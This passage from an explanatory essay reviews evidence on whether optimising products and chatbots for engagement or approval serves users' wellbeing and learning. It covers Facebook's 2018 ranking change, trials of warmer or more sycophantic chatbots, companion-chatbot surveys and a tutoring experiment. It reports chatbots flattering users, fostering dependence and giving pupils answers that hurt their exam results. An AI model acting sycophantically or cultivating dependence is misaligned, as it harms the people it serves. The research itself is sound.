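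The two YouTube cases and Facebook's removal of quality terms all support running experiments for longer. They provide little evidence about wellbeing, because the later measure in each case was still how much people used the product. The sample is also selective, since executives have more reason to discuss a change that reduced watch time only temporarily than one that was good for viewers but permanently lost money.

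Facebook's 2018 change is the most instructive of the four because the company defended it on grounds of wellbeing. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that research linked better wellbeing to using social media to connect with people we care about, and that passively reading articles or watching videos might not have the same benefit. Facebook therefore planned to show more posts that friends and relatives would discuss, but the ranking it used gave large weights to predicted comments and reshares.

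According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties had responded to the change by posting more divisive or sensational material, because it drew comments. By the time of the report, Facebook had begun to scale back the change. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, as Cunningham and colleagues also describe.

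Facebook started from a plausible link between talking to friends and feeling well, but it rewarded comments, which are easy to count and which strangers can also provoke. Even if the original research was right about friends, it could have been a poor guide to what would happen once every publisher was competing for comments. The documents are evidence that posts became angrier, but not that users became unhappier, because the public record contains no experiment in which Facebook compared users' wellbeing under the old and new rankings.

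### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Nobody has published a trial of a chatbot trained for its users' long-term wellbeing. The closest trial varied how hard a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user, a tendency that training on immediate approval may encourage. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Larger multiples of the vector made the model joke, express feelings and take a personal interest in the user, while negative multiples made it formal and distant.

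They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows are in points out of 100 and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
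| How likeable it was | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The warmer chatbots were more engaging than the colder ones, lifted people's mood and made them want to use the chatbots more. But they were no more helpful, and after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a composite of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (a composite of loneliness and social connection). A reward function with terms for engagement and mood would have scored the warmer chatbots well above the colder ones.

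The warmer versions' lead in engagement ratings also shrank, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. People had tired a little of the friendly chatbots and grown to like the formal ones. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations is therefore likely to overestimate how much its users want warmth. Waiting a month before asking for ratings would reduce the error, but people would still rate the warmer versions higher.

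Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended, and liking by how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that the warmer versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. Because the estimate classifies people by trends in their own noisy ratings and comes from a one-sided test, it suggests a risk but does not reliably measure its size. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is also not a harm in itself.

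The moderately warm version, at half the maximum strength, produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had grown warmer each year. The typical 2025 model was at a little over a quarter of the maximum, so further warming would bring it closer to the level that produced the most attachment.

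Other experiments have tested for effects on people's relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a representative American sample. By the end, people were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Those who preferred the sycophantic style did so because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

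That result and the null result for social health may both be right. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, which is different from agreement, because a chatbot can be friendly while telling people they are wrong. Also, their scales measure loneliness and how many friends and relatives people can rely on, which may change more slowly than how satisfying people found yesterday's conversation with a sister. If so, lower satisfaction could be an early sign of a loss that the broader scales would pick up later, or it could pass, and three or four weeks is too short to tell which.

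Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a different change, personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, they had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to the earlier conversations, another to the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third to neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers might have credited personalisation with the effects of repeated use. The trial mainly examined closeness, reliance and willingness to disclose things, so it cannot show that personalisation makes people better off.

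### Does talking to a chatbot help?

Two further trials, often cited in debates about what chatbots should optimise, varied how people talked to a chatbot or what they talked about, but did not change its training. They are therefore better read as tests of chatbot use.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they preregistered questions about how the type of chatbot and the topic affected loneliness, time with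 other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The finding that attracted attention was that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. On average, people became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could have been due to the season.

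The results for voice also need careful interpretation. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those with either voice were a little less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the voices also made people use the chatbot for longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while six minutes was typical for the expressive voice. If keen users tend to become lonelier, text will look worse than voice in this comparison even if the two have the same effect. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid this problem.

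In the second trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The control group's figure suggests that some people will say they followed the advice whatever they talked about, though a few may really have followed advice about a hobby.

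People followed advice on serious matters almost as readily as other advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported doing what the chatbot suggested. But discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's wellbeing compared with discussing a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. Following advice is a form of engagement that a company might take as proof that the advice was valuable, but here it rose without a matching gain in wellbeing.

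The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to be more cautious or to give more practical suggestions made no reliable difference to whether people followed its advice. Giving it their personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who had the personalised version reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up than those who had the ordinary one. This is one of the few positive effects on wellbeing from any change to a chatbot, but it comes from a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional or social health when they gave a chatbot a memory of a month's conversations. Someone should replicate the personalisation result before building an objective on it.

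Personal topics led to slightly worse outcomes than the alternatives in all three trials that varied the topic. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice, again among people who spent the same time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.11. Neither trial compared these groups with people who had no conversations. Kirk and colleagues did have a second group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation. Compared with that group, people who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were better off. This suggests that discussing emotions failed to bring a benefit more than it caused harm, although the researchers did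 not randomise people between the two groups.

A temporary dip in wellbeing would be acceptable if it led to a later gain, as with the frightened driver who practises. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such a gain and didn't find one. Perhaps one conversation is too little, or perhaps a general-purpose chatbot responds attentively but doesn't help solve the problem. None of these trials tested a system designed for therapy.

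### People who use chatbots for company

Surveys of people who choose to use companion chatbots report much larger differences. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Those who said companionship was their main reason for using it had wellbeing about 0.48 standard deviations lower than the rest (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The difference was greater among people who used the service intensively or told the characters more about themselves.

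The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarizes it for the public. The study's design doesn't fully support that headline, because the researchers surveyed people only once and didn't assign anyone to use a companion. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the AI for companionship, so some of the unhappiness probably predated that use.

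The difference is eight times as large as the biggest effect on emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Selection alone could produce a gap like that. Suppose depression lowers wellbeing by one standard deviation, and 60% of companionship users are depressed compared with 12% of other users. The two groups would then differ by 0.48 standard deviations even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Alternatively, companion chatbots may have larger effects in everyday use than in an experiment, because people may confide in them for hours a day over years. A trial with ten minutes of use a day would miss those larger effects.

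The same survey suggests caution in using engagement as a proxy for either good or poor wellbeing. Across all users, more intense use went with higher wellbeing. But the intensity scale, adapted from one for Facebook, may partly reflect enthusiasm, since people who were proud of using chatbots or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing. Companionship was also more common than people's stated reasons suggested. Only 11.8% chose it as their main use, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". A company that looked for vulnerable users by asking people to select their main use would miss most of these people, although many of them may be fine.

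Following people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier. This pattern suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other, but a third factor, such as worsening health, could increase both. Only random assignment would rule this out.

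### Better practice, worse exams

Learning, the goal of a tutoring program, is easier to measure than wellbeing, and one lesson can show the gap between that goal and a proxy for it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher went over some mathematics, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, and a second had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints and held back the answers.

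In practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils who had only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group. The table applies these percentages to an invented starting score of 30 out of 100.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
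|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 68 | 30 |

Many pupils had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers. A system that learned from practice scores would select the chatbot over books, although it left pupils knowing less. Asking the pupils would not have exposed the problem, because those who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less.

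The tutor's instructions removed most of the harm, but pupils' much higher practice scores did not lead to higher exam scores. A designer who rewarded practice scores would have chosen the better of the two chatbots but overestimated how much it taught. It would be better to reward what pupils can do without the chatbot, which schools can measure with a test that every pupil already takes.
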